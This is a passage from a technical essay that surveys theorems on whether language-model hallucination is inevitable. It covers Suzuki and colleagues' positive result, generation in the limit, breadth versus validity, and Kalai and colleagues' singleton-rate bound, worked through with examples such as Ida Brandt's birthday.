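or about one in a million. Infinitely many prompts are longer than 20 characters, so this model errs infinitely often, just as the diagonal theorems conclude. If it could handle prompts of up to 30 characters, its error rate would fall to about one in a billion, and the number of prompts it gets wrong would still be infinite.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that one training procedure can achieve low error rates whatever the truth is. For any ground truth *F* without empty sets, any prompt distribution μ and any tolerances $\varepsilon_H$ and $\varepsilon_T$ above zero, enough good training data will produce a model *h* such that

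$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h)<\varepsilon_H\big)\geq 1-\varepsilon_T.$$

The outer probability allows for an unlucky sample of training data. "Good" means that the training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution μ as users' prompts, and that every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues admit the condition on answers is strong, but they think the argument essentially works as long as the most common answer to each prompt is acceptable.

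The amount of data needed depends on how long prompts tend to be. If developers have a suitable lower bound on the share of prompts up to each length, they can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance. Without one, enough data will still bring the error rate below any tolerance, but developers cannot know beforehand how much they need.

The procedure in the proof memorizes every prompt in the training data with its answer, and returns an empty string for any other prompt. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so a large enough sample will contain nearly all the short prompts that users are likely to send. The model may fail on longer prompts, but one can set the length limit high enough that these are rare. Suzuki and colleagues use this model only to prove the theorem and do not recommend building it.

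The definition has no separate category for abstention, so the empty string counts as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. If we count it as an abstention, the memorizing model never states anything false, however few examples it has seen. The theorem then describes how the model's coverage grows with the data.

The positive theorem is consistent with the diagonal one because, even for the ground truth on which every model errs infinitely often, the prompts that a trained model gets wrong can have an arbitrarily small total probability. Suzuki and colleagues explain in their slides that they make no assumptions about the ground truth because the claim they oppose covers every algorithm and every dataset in the worst case. To counter it, they need one algorithm and one kind of dataset that succeed in the worst case too.

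### The probability of a wrong answer to one prompt

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* uses a different probability. It considers models that answer at random, and for a fixed prompt *s* it adds up the probability that the model gives to unacceptable answers:

$$H(h,s)=\sum_{y\notin F(s)}P_h(y\mid s).$$

In the diagonal proof for this variant, each model has its own prompt, for which every answer is acceptable except the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model that gives this answer a probability of 90 per cent is wrong 90 per cent of the time on that prompt. But the theorem must also hold for models that spread their probability evenly, so it guarantees only an error probability above some tolerance smaller than 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of possible answers. If answers are ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 1/*N* is 10⁻⁵⁰. If answers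 can have any length, *N* is infinite and no positive tolerance holds for all models.

This guarantee is also for one prompt per model, and users may never send that prompt. An overall error rate has to take into account both the model's randomness and how often each prompt occurs:

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,H(h,s).$$

For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, *H*(*h*, *s*) is 0 or 1, and this sum is the hallucination probability that Suzuki and colleagues use. Measuring the probability of wrong answers to a single prompt therefore does not make the diagonal argument practically relevant.

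### The demand for data and memory

For prompts of the lengths in the example above, written with 26 letters and a space, the bound in the positive theorem of Suzuki and colleagues requires about 10³⁸ examples to bring the error rate below two in a million. Training data typically contain trillions of tokens, which is too few by more than twenty powers of ten.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no training procedure can avoid this in every case. For any procedure and any number *m* of examples, some ground truth and prompt distribution give an average error rate of at least one half. In such a case there are at least 2*m* equally likely prompts, and their answers follow no pattern that the procedure could learn. The examples cover at most half of the prompts, and the procedure can only guess at the others. They also calculate that in some cases the error rate is at least a quarter with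 probability at least one third.

So the worst case can produce high error rates as well as infinitely many errors. The two results are compatible because the order of "for every" and "there is" differs again. Any fixed amount of data is too little for some prompt distribution, although enough data exists for each distribution taken on its own.

Suzuki and colleagues reply that real models do not need so much data, because they can exploit regularities in natural language. Their theorem leaves out these regularities so that it applies in the same general setting as the diagonal argument. I think this is a fair defence of the theorem as a rebuttal, but they also make claims that go beyond rebuttal.

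They conclude that wherever hallucination is a practical problem, the dataset or the algorithm causes it, even if nobody could assemble a dataset that would prevent it. In that case, developers cannot avoid the errors, although computability theory is not the reason. Regularities of language also help little with facts like Ida Brandt's birthday, which nobody can infer from other people's birthdays.

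The memorizing model also needs unlimited memory. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a model with limited memory that has to tell a set of random facts from a much larger set of plausible non-facts. They assume perfect data and require the model to reject every statement outside the known facts, so it never has to guess about missing information. Even so, the model's most efficient strategy is to accept some non-facts with high confidence.

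The formula gives the least memory a model needs per fact. A model that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of non-facts needs about log₂(1/ε) bits. That is 10 bits for an error rate of one in a thousand and 20 bits for one in a million. If the model may reject half of the facts, an error rate of one in a million requires only about 9 bits. A model with little memory can therefore state fewer falsehoods by declining more questions that it could have answered.

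Guo and Li observed the predicted confident errors in small models trained on random strings and in larger models trained further on book identification numbers. Their theorem is about patternless facts, and they note that the limit no longer applies when a model can look up facts in an external source.

### Shifting prompts and costly errors

The positive theorem also assumes that users keep sending the kinds of prompts in the training data. Suppose the model in the example, which fails on prompts longer than 20 characters, becomes popular with people who paste in whole documents, and half of all prompts now exceed that length. Its error rate rises from one in a million to one half, although the model has not changed. If instead no prompt becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the error rate can rise at most tenfold.

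Bowen Xu accepts the conclusion of Suzuki and colleagues where future prompts match the training data, but he argues that an intelligent system has to cope with a world where they may not match. For example, an AI system exploring another planet cannot expect conditions to resemble those on Earth. He considers errors of memory correctable and errors of generalization inevitable. He does not count outdated answers, such as naming Chang'an as the capital of China, as hallucinations, although they are errors under any definition based on the current truth.

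His argument does not prove that errors are inevitable. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey to illustrate that past experience cannot guarantee a correct prediction. The turkey is fed every day and expects to be fed again, until one day it is slaughtered. But a turkey kept as a pet could follow the same rule all its life and never be wrong. Proving that errors must occur would also require assuming that the world will change in a way that makes the model's predictions wrong.

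Even if prompts do not shift, a low error rate may not be good enough. Suzuki and colleagues compare rare hallucinations to the errors that engineers accept in data compression, where Claude Shannon's source coding theorem permits a code to ignore a large set of possible messages if their total probability is tiny. They acknowledge that whether such errors are acceptable can depend on the application.

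At the example's error rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would give about 950 wrong answers daily. This may be tolerable for film trivia but not for drug doses. If no error costs more than *C*, the average cost per prompt is at most *C*/1,048,576. Without such a maximum, the error rate does not limit the average cost. For example, if an error on a prompt of length *L* cost $2^L$ pounds, each length above 20 would add one pound to the average, so the average would be infinite.

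## What departure from the training data can mean

The memorizing model in Suzuki and colleagues' proof returns a stored answer or an empty string. Measured against the truth, it goes wrong wherever its examples do. Measured against its training data, it never states anything wrong, even if the data are full of mistakes. Whether a more useful model could do as well depends on what counts as departing from the data. A statement might be:

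- *absent*: the data do not contain it;
- *out of range*: the source of the data could never have produced it;
- *contradictory*: it conflicts with something in the data;
- *unsupported*: the data neither contain it nor allow anyone to infer it.

Papers do not always distinguish text that contradicts the training data from text that the data does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as text "not consistent with the training data", which suggests a contradiction. But its example is a claim about the extinction of the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885. There is no such animal, so the claim is unsupported, but presumably nothing in the data contradicts it.

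The same difference separates extrinsic from intrinsic hallucinations about documents that a user supplies. In an intrinsic example from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, although the source article gives 2019.

Liu and colleagues label each claim true, false or unknown, and count only false claims as hallucinations. If the training data are the reference, a guess at a birthday that the data do not mention is "unknown", so it is not a hallucination. Bang and colleagues would call it one, as they do a description of a bookstore that does not exist.

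### Birthdays and a sum

Suppose the training data are a sample of issues from a newspaper archive. One issue in the archive correctly gives Ida Brandt's birthday as 9 October, another misprints it as 9 November, and no other issue mentions her. In case 1 below, the sample contains neither issue. In case 3 it contains only the correct one, and in cases 2 and 4 only the misprint. The last row gives a correct sum that appears in no issue, although the sample includes a children's page that teaches addition.

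| The model states | Absent? | Out of range? | Contradictory? | Unsupported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 9 October, a lucky guess | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2. 9 November, the misprint | No | No | No | No |
| 3. 2 May, against the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. 9 October, against the misprint | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. 48,213 + 7,096 = 55,309 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No two columns agree. The sum is the clearest test because it is both absent and out of range, yet nobody would want to call it a hallucination. We could avoid this result by defining the source as everything the newspaper's staff might have written, not just what they printed. That would bring the sum within range, but it might also bring in many falsehoods.

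Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use a range-based definition from Kalai and Vempala. The facts are the statements the source produces with positive probability, and all other statements are hallucinations. They acknowledge that this definition does not depend on whether a statement is true in the ordinary sense. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. They also point out that nobody can tell from the data alone how much a model hallucinates in this sense, because many sources could have produced the same data. In case 1, someone who has only the sample cannot tell whether 9 October appears elsewhere in the archive.

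Whether an output contradicts the training data depends on background knowledge. "2 May" conflicts with "9 October" only because a person has just one birthday. If the data called Ida Brandt a piano tuner and the model called her a violinist, the two descriptions would not conflict, because she could be both.

Whether the training data support a statement depends on which inferences are allowed. If only direct statements count, the sum is unsupported. If anything that follows logically counts, then data that include the axioms of arithmetic support every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. The undecidability results that Imamura uses imply that no program could then sort all statements correctly into supported and unsupported.

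The misprint passes in all four columns. Models do repeat errors from their training data, and Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes of error under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out". But their theorems assume error-free data. On that assumption, a false statement can never have support in the data, so their lower bound on false statements is also a lower bound on unsupported ones. A lower bound on unsupported statements would not be a lower bound on false ones, because a lucky guess is unsupported but true. If the data contain misprints, a false statement can have support, so the bound on false statements no longer carries over to unsupported ones.

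If the sample contained both issues, one would contradict the misprint and the other would support it. Under Bang and colleagues' rule, the misprint would not count as a hallucination, because the rule exempts anything that some part of the data supports.

### Why absence settles nothing

If every statement absent from the training data counts as a hallucination, then any model that ever produces a new statement hallucinates, whether the statement is a false birthday or a correct sum. Hallucination is then inevitable, but only trivially, because "new" and "absent from the data" mean the same thing. Das and Srivastava avoid this by calling the production of absent statements "innovation" and asking when it leads to hallucination.

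A model can avoid hallucination in this sense just as trivially by only reciting its data, because it then never produces a statement that isn't in the data. If the data contain no contradictions, this model also passes the other three tests. A proof that departure from the data is unavoidable can therefore apply only to models that are required to do more than recite.

### Generating without identifying

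Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, require every output to be new. In their model, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or, as in most of their examples, a set of whole numbers. An adversary secretly chooses a language *K* from a list of candidates $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$ and then shows the learner one string from *K* at each step. The strings can come in any order, as long as every string in *K* eventually appears.

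After each step *t*, the learner has seen a set of strings $S_t$ and must output a string $a_t$. It can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is *K*, and nobody tells it whether its outputs are valid. It succeeds if there is a step $t^*$ such that

$$a_t\in K\setminus S_t\quad\text{for every } t\geq t^*.$$

From then on, every output is a valid string the learner has not yet seen. A string is invalid if it is outside *K*. This is the definition of error by range, because *K* is everything the source will ever produce. The learner cannot copy misprints, because every example is valid by assumption.

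*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a collection that contains the set of all integers and, for every integer *m*, the set of all integers from *m* upwards. A learner that has seen 4, 0 and 7 can output 8, which belongs to every set in the collection that contains 7. By always adding one to the largest number so far, it produces a new valid number at every step.

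The learner does this without finding out which language it is dealing with, and for this collection it could not find out. Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from valid examples alone is often impossible. A learner identifies *K* in the limit if, from some step on, it always names the right candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan retell the argument for a larger collection, but it works for this one too:

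1. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on. At some point the learner has to guess "all integers from 0 upwards", since that may be the whole language.
2. The adversary then adds −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upwards".
3. It adds −2, and continues in this way forever.

The complete list contains every integer, so *K* was the set of all integers, and the learner has named a wrong candidate infinitely often.

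Dana Angluin later characterized the collections that avoid this problem. In such a collection, each language has a finite subset that no smaller language in the collection contains in full, and an algorithm can list that subset. The set of all integers has no such subset here, because any finite set of integers is also contained in "all integers from *m* upwards" for some *m*.

This is harder than the learning problem in Xu and colleagues' appendix, where every wrong function was eventually ruled out by an example, because here no example ever rules out a candidate that is too large. If the first candidate is the set of all integers and *K* is the set of even numbers, every example is consistent with that candidate, and a learner that relies on it may output odd numbers forever.

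Kleinberg and Mullainathan nevertheless prove that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning every collection whose members fit into a single list, finite or infinite. In the simplest version, the learner does the following at step *t*:

1. Take the first *t* candidates and discard any that lack a string seen so far.
2. Among the rest, keep a candidate only if it lies inside every undiscarded candidate that comes before it on the list.
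3. Output an unseen string from the last candidate kept.

Suppose $L_n$ is the set of positive multiples of *n*, *K* is $L_4$, and the adversary begins with 12, 8, 4, 16. The learner always outputs the smallest unseen number in the candidate it uses.

| Step | New example | Candidate used | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $L_1$ | 1 | No |
| 2 | 8 | $L_2$ | 2 | No |
| 3 | 4 | $L_2$ | 2 | No |
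| 4 | 16 | $L_4$ | 20 | Yes |

After step 4 the learner makes no more mistakes, because no later candidate contains the number 4.

In the general proof, only finitely many candidates come before *K* on the list. If one of them lacks a string of *K*, the adversary must eventually show that string, which rules the candidate out. Once all such candidates are gone, *K* lies inside every earlier candidate that remains, so the learner keeps *K*. Any later candidate on the list that the learner keeps must lie inside *K*, so all its strings are valid, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) also explains.

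No program can decide in every case whether one infinite set lies inside another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead compares only the beginnings of the sets, using longer beginnings as it runs.

The theorem is a possibility result with a weakness similar to that of Suzuki and colleagues' positive theorem. The learner can never determine whether it has made its last mistake. For a finite collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can state in advance how many distinct examples are enough. For an infinite one, Charikar and Pabbaraju give another algorithm, for which the number depends on *K* but not on the order of the examples. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that if the examples are drawn at random, the probability of error can fall exponentially with their number. However, how fast it falls depends on the unknown source.

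The learner also chooses its own topics, so it can produce valid statements forever without mentioning Ida Brandt, whereas a chatbot's users choose the topic. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a version in which the adversary supplies prompts for the learner to complete, but the basic theorem and most of the work that followed are about unprompted text.

### The demand for breadth

The learner that adds one to the largest number so far never makes a mistake, but once it has seen 0 it never outputs a negative number, even if *K* contains all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same tendency in their general algorithm, which starts with candidates that are too large and ends with ever smaller parts of *K*. They compared the early errors to hallucination and the later narrowness to mode collapse, in which an image generator, for example, produces only a few kinds of picture. They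 left open whether a learner could have both validity and breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues answer no for a large class of learners. They consider a generator that can produce many different strings at any one time, and they look at its range, the set of strings to which it gives positive probability. Exact breadth means that this range eventually consists of all the unseen strings in *K* and nothing else. Their theorem has two conditions:

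- No learner can identify the collection in the limit.
- For any string, a program can decide whether the generator could ever output it.

Under these conditions, no generator achieves exact breadth for every language in the collection. The second condition is mild, since any generator that writes one token at a time meets it.

The proof turns a generator into an identifier. If a generator's range, together with the examples, were eventually equal to *K*, a learner could compare this combined set with each candidate on a growing number of strings and pick the first candidate that agreed on all the strings checked so far. Every wrong candidate before *K* would eventually disagree on some string, so the learner would identify *K*, which the first condition rules out.

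Charikar and Pabbaraju set a weaker requirement, which they call exhaustive generation. The examples may stop at any time after some step, and the generator then continues without them. It may produce finitely many invalid strings. The examples, its earlier outputs and the strings it produces after the examples stop must together cover *K*.

Even this is impossible for the collection containing the set of all integers and, for each integer *m*, the set of integers from *m* upwards. The adversary again lists 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because *K* might start at 0, the generator must eventually reach a step after which it would produce only finitely many numbers below 0 if it received no more input. The adversary then adds −1 and waits until the generator would produce only finitely many numbers below −1, and so on. The full list contains every integer, but at infinitely many steps the generator would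 miss all but finitely many negative numbers if it received no more input.

This proof makes no assumption about how the generator works, but it applies to one particular collection. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers every unidentifiable collection, but only for generators that meet their second condition. Both groups later determined more precisely which collections allow each kind of breadth.

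Another of Charikar and Pabbaraju's examples shows that the choice of definition matters. It is a collection containing the set of all integers and every set formed by removing exactly one integer from it. A generator can ignore its examples and write 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It makes at most one mistake and covers the whole target set, so it generates exhaustively. But exact breadth is impossible, because no generator can determine whether an integer is missing and, if so, which one.

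| What the learner must do | All integers; all from *m* upwards | All integers; all but one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat valid strings | Possible | Possible |
| Eventually produce only new valid strings | Possible | Possible |
| Generate exhaustively | Impossible | Possible |
| Achieve exact breadth | Impossible | Impossible |
| Identify the language | Impossible | Impossible |
| Achieve exact breadth when told which strings are invalid | Possible | Possible |

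The last row follows from another of Gold's results. If the examples include invalid strings, labelled as such, a learner can identify any language in a countable collection, and Kalavasis and colleagues use this to achieve generation with breadth. In the first collection, suppose the learner has seen −2 as a valid string and then learns that −5 is invalid. Only the languages that start at −4, −3 or −2 are still possible. Kalavasis and colleagues take the result as a theoretical reason to give models feedback on bad outputs after their initial training.

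They also try two weaker demands. Approximate breadth allows a generator to miss finitely many valid strings but not to produce invalid ones. Unambiguous generation allows both kinds of mistake, as long as the range differs from *K* in fewer strings than from any other candidate. For unidentifiable collections, a generator that satisfies the second condition and whose range eventually stops changing still cannot meet either demand.

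Measuring breadth as a proportion gives a different result. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that, for any countable collection, eventually produces only valid strings and still covers half of *K*. This means that among the first *n* strings of *K* in a fixed order, the share that the algorithm ever outputs is at least one half in the limit. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up the other half.

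Kalavasis and colleagues summarize their main theorem informally by saying that a language model with breadth must hallucinate. This is accurate for exact breadth, but hallucination here means giving positive probability to even one invalid string. A model that gives every string some probability has complete breadth by this measure and hallucinates trivially, as Kalai and Vempala mention. The theorem is more informative about generators that can give strings zero probability, but even for those it doesn't establish a minimum frequency of invalid output.

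They use "hallucination" more narrowly in ordinary prose than in their theorems. In a footnote, they exclude errors copied from the training data and miscalculations such as 1 + 1 = 3, and reserve the word for plausible falsehoods of unclear origin. In the theorems, every string outside *K* counts as a hallucination, wherever it comes from.

### Allowing a rate of invalid strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner may make only finitely many mistakes. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow infinitely many but limit their rate. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to *t* at which the output is invalid or already seen, a learner has a hallucination rate of at most β when

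$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{|W_t|}{t}\leq\beta.$$

The share of bad steps may rise above β for a while, but in the long run it cannot stay above β by any fixed margin.

Countable collections don't need this relaxation, because finitely many mistakes are always enough. It matters only for uncountable collections, which are too large to fit into any list. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every β above 0 and up to 1, some collection allows generation at rate β but at no lower rate.

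With another of their collections, the learner must make infinitely many mistakes, even though the rate of mistakes can be zero. The collection is built on a tree that splits in two at every level. Each branching point on level *d* holds *d* strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the top. Once the learner has seen one string from a branching point, it knows that the others there are valid and can output them. It has to guess only when the adversary has used up all the strings at that point, and the adversary can then continue down the branch the learner did not guess.

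If the adversary goes down level by level, it can force up to 100 mistakes on the 5,050 strings in the first 100 levels, or about 2 per cent. On the 500,500 strings in the first 1,000 levels, it can force up to 1,000 mistakes, or 0.2 per cent. The share of mistakes tends to zero while their number grows without limit, as in the example of a model that fails only on very long prompts.

The collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers is the other extreme. The adversary always picks a number larger than any that it or the learner has produced so far. None of the learner's outputs are valid, so its rate is 1. As in Xu and colleagues' diagonal proofs, what is true depends on the learner's answers.

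Assuming countability amounts to assuming that there is a pattern to find, which real birthdays do not have. Suppose there are endlessly many people, each of whom could have been born on any date. The possible assignments of dates to people are uncountable, and an adversary who sets each date after the learner guesses it can make every guess wrong. If the dates instead follow one of a countable list of rules, then by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, a learner would eventually state correct birthdays for people it had never read about.

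Panigrahi and colleagues construct collections for which a learner cannot increase breadth by making more mistakes, or lower its rate of mistakes by giving up breadth. For any rate β above 0 and any breadth α up to one half, there is such a collection that a learner can generate with exactly that rate and breadth. They do not show how common these collections are, and whether tolerating a higher rate can ever increase breadth is still an open question.

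A low rate can also be misleading, since a learner may repeat a few valid strings many times but produce a different invalid string with each mistake, so that most of its distinct outputs are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove similar results for learners that never repeat an output.

In all these theorems, an invalid string is one outside *K*. A learner can avoid such strings completely by repeating its examples. For any countable collection, it can also eventually avoid them while producing only new strings. If exact breadth is required, this becomes impossible for many collections, but it is possible again if the learner also receives labelled invalid examples. Whether error is inevitable therefore depends on what the model has to produce and what it can learn from, as well as on how error is defined.

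## Calibrated models and facts seen only once

The theorems about generation concern learners that must produce new strings or achieve breadth. Kalai and Vempala require neither, but assume that the model's probabilities match how often statements appear in the source of its training data, and from this derive a minimum rate of false statements.

### Arbitrary facts and calibration

Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Ida Brandt's birthday is also an arbitrary fact. The theorem does not cover the inequality 17 < 252,395, because a model can learn the rule behind it.

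The model trains on *N* documents, which are independent draws from a fixed source, and then writes text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala make four assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one statement of the relevant kind.
- The source produces only true statements, and could produce any of them.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all statements absent from them are equally likely to be true, and the source is expected to produce each of them equally often.

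Kalai and Vempala call the last assumption the most important. It means that the training data contain no evidence about which unseen statements are true.

The theorem also has a term for calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this definition to whole statements, not single words. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word, but they mostly wrote gibberish.

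The source produces statement *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the model produces it with probability *g*(*y*). The model is calibrated if, for every *y*, *g*(*y*) equals the average of *p* over all statements to which the model gives that same probability. Miscalibration is half the sum, over all statements, of the absolute differences between *g*(*y*) and this average.

Suppose the source produces four true statements with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gives them 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 is calibrated, because the source's probabilities average 0.3 for the first two statements and 0.2 for the last two. Now suppose the training data lack the fourth statement, and a model produces only the other three, in the same proportions as the source. It gives those three 0.1 too much in total and the fourth 0.1 too little, so its miscalibration is 0.1. In general, a model that only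 recites its training data is miscalibrated by the total probability of the statements missing from those data.

### Why facts seen once measure what is missing

That probability is called the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

A training set might contain ten examples that each give someone's birthday, with five about Einstein, three about a film star, one about Ida Brandt and one about her brother. If one of the examples about Einstein or the film star is removed, the other nine still contain the same fact, but this isn't true for Ida Brandt or her brother. So two of the ten examples would have been new to someone who had seen only the other nine, which suggests a chance of about 0.2 that the next example will be new. This figure is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once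 divided by the number of training examples.

The mathematics is short. If the source produces fact *i* with probability $p_i$, the fact is missing from *N* examples with probability $(1-p_i)^N$ and appears exactly once with probability $Np_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. The expected values are therefore

$$\text{missing mass: }\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N,\qquad \text{singleton rate: }\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

The exponents differ by one, and the sums differ by at most 1/*N*.

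This estimate assumes independent draws, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data do not meet this condition. Developers also try hard to remove duplicates. If a filter kept only one copy of each fact, every fact would be a singleton, but the source would be no more likely to produce a new one.

### The bound and its terms

Write |*F*| for the number of true statements, |*H*| for the number of false ones and *g*(*H*) for the probability that the model produces a false one. In its simplest form, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

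$$g(H)\;\geq\;\text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt N}.$$

The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, and the last term allows for error in that estimate, which is 0.0007 with 100 million examples. The third term allows for the chance that the model's new statements are true, and it is tiny if false statements outnumber true ones by billions to one.

The proof has three steps:

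1. The source gives the unseen facts a total probability close to the singleton rate.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about the same total. Averaging over groups can shift some probability to statements in the data, but not much, because there are so many more unseen statements.
3. Nearly all unseen statements are false and the model cannot tell which ones are true, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

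Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound on the rate of false statements cannot be raised much in general. They describe a model that spreads a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen statements, and the remaining probability evenly over the statements in its training data. With high probability this model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements never exceeds the singleton rate. They admit that it would be a poor language model.

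Birthdays do not suit this version of the theorem. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, far more than a singleton rate of 0.2. Birthdays also violate the equal-likelihood assumption, because anyone who has read that Ida Brandt was born on 9 October knows the other 364 dates are wrong. Kalai and Vempala have a version for such cases, but its third term is even larger.

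### Generating and classifying

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues removes this difficulty by comparing text generation with a classification test. Half of the test consists of valid statements from the source, and the other half of random picks from the set *E* of plausible errors. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. If *V* is the set of valid statements, then

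$$\text{generation error}\;\geq\;2\times\text{classification error}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the statements the model accepts.

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors in generation. If it accepts an error, it produces that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. If it rejects valid statements that the source often produces, a calibrated model must still give the rejected statements as much total probability as the source does. Each rejected statement gets no more than 1/|*E*|, so at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total can go to valid statements, and the rest goes to errors.

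So a calibrated model that rarely generates errors must also be a good classifier. If no classifier can distinguish valid statements from errors, no calibrated model can avoid generating errors.

This theorem needs calibration only at the threshold 1/|*E*|. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining brings δ close to zero. If the accepted statements together had too much or too little probability, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would reduce the training loss. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, no such improvement remains once training reaches a minimum.

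The theorem also applies to errors that don't involve arbitrary facts. A model that sees only the last two words must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" the same way it continues the sentence beginning with "He". If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence can avoid this mistake.

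### The floor for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, the 2025 paper adds prompts and abstention. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of all other prompts. The training data contain answers to some prompts and may contain "I don't know" as the response to others, which never counts as an error. A singleton is now a prompt that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data.

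The main step of the proof is to treat the birthdays of people the training data do not mention as if they were drawn at random after training. This works because the data contain no information about those birthdays. Suppose the classifier accepts *k* of the 365 dates for such a person. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − *k*/365, and on average it accepts a share *k*/365 of the false ones. The average of these two error rates is one half, whatever *k* is. In their diagonal proofs, by contrast, Xu and colleagues choose the truth to contradict the model.

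Doubling the classification error gives the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates that. This leads to Theorem 2, which became Theorem 3 in the version that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{error rate}\;\geq\;\text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt *c*. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is only 0.005. The table shows the floor for a singleton rate of 0.2.

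| Training examples *N* | Sampling term | Floor, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.71, which is uninformative because error rates cannot be negative. The bound falls this low because the proof has to allow for unlikely samples. A model with so little data could still make many errors. Another result in the paper puts the missing mass between about 0.09 and 0.31 even in this case.

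Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. It memorizes the answers in its training data. For any other prompt, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 0.201.

This model gets every singleton right. If the training data mention Ida Brandt once and never mention her brother, the model gives her birthday correctly and guesses his. The number of singletons indicates how many people are missing from the data, and the model's errors are about those people.

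The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If 80 of 100 examples are about Einstein and the other 20 are about 20 different people, the rate is 0.2, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The error rate also weights each prompt by how often it occurs in the source. The rate users encounter will therefore be higher than the theorem suggests if they ask mainly about obscure people, and lower if they ask mainly about Einstein.

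Abstention does not refute the theorem, because a model that abstains too often is no longer calibrated. Suppose a model answers correctly about everyone in its data and says "I don't know" about everyone else. It makes no errors, but it abstains on some prompts that the source would have answered. δ then equals the missing mass, about 0.2, so the floor disappears.

### From false to unsupported

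The 2025 paper says its bound also covers hallucinations defined as statements not grounded in the training data, because "a generated factual error cannot be grounded in factually correct training data".

This holds only for error-free data, and a lower bound on unsupported statements would not be a lower bound on false ones. The table illustrates both points with 1,000 questions, 800 about people in the data and 200 about others. The model repeats what its data contain and guesses the other answers.

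| Facts and data | False answers | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Birthdays, no misprints | About 199 | 200 |
| Birthdays, misprints behind 40 answers | About 239 | 200 |
| Yes-or-no facts, no misprints | About 100 | 200 |

In the first row, the numbers of unsupported and false answers are almost equal, because a random date is right only once in 365 guesses. In the last row, half of the guesses are right, so the number of unsupported answers is a poor estimate of the number of false ones.

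In the second row, the data contain errors. Kalai and colleagues expect faulty data to increase the error rate, and here it adds 40 false answers. Those 40 answers repeat something in the data, so the number of unsupported answers stays the same. Treating the bound on false statements as a bound on unsupported ones would therefore count 39 too many. If the model abstained on the other 200 questions, it would still give 40 false answers but no unsupported ones.

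The 200 unsupported answers do not depend on what is true. They arise because the model answers questions about people its data do not mention. Researchers can therefore study them directly by measuring how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its data.

### Innovation and equal likelihood

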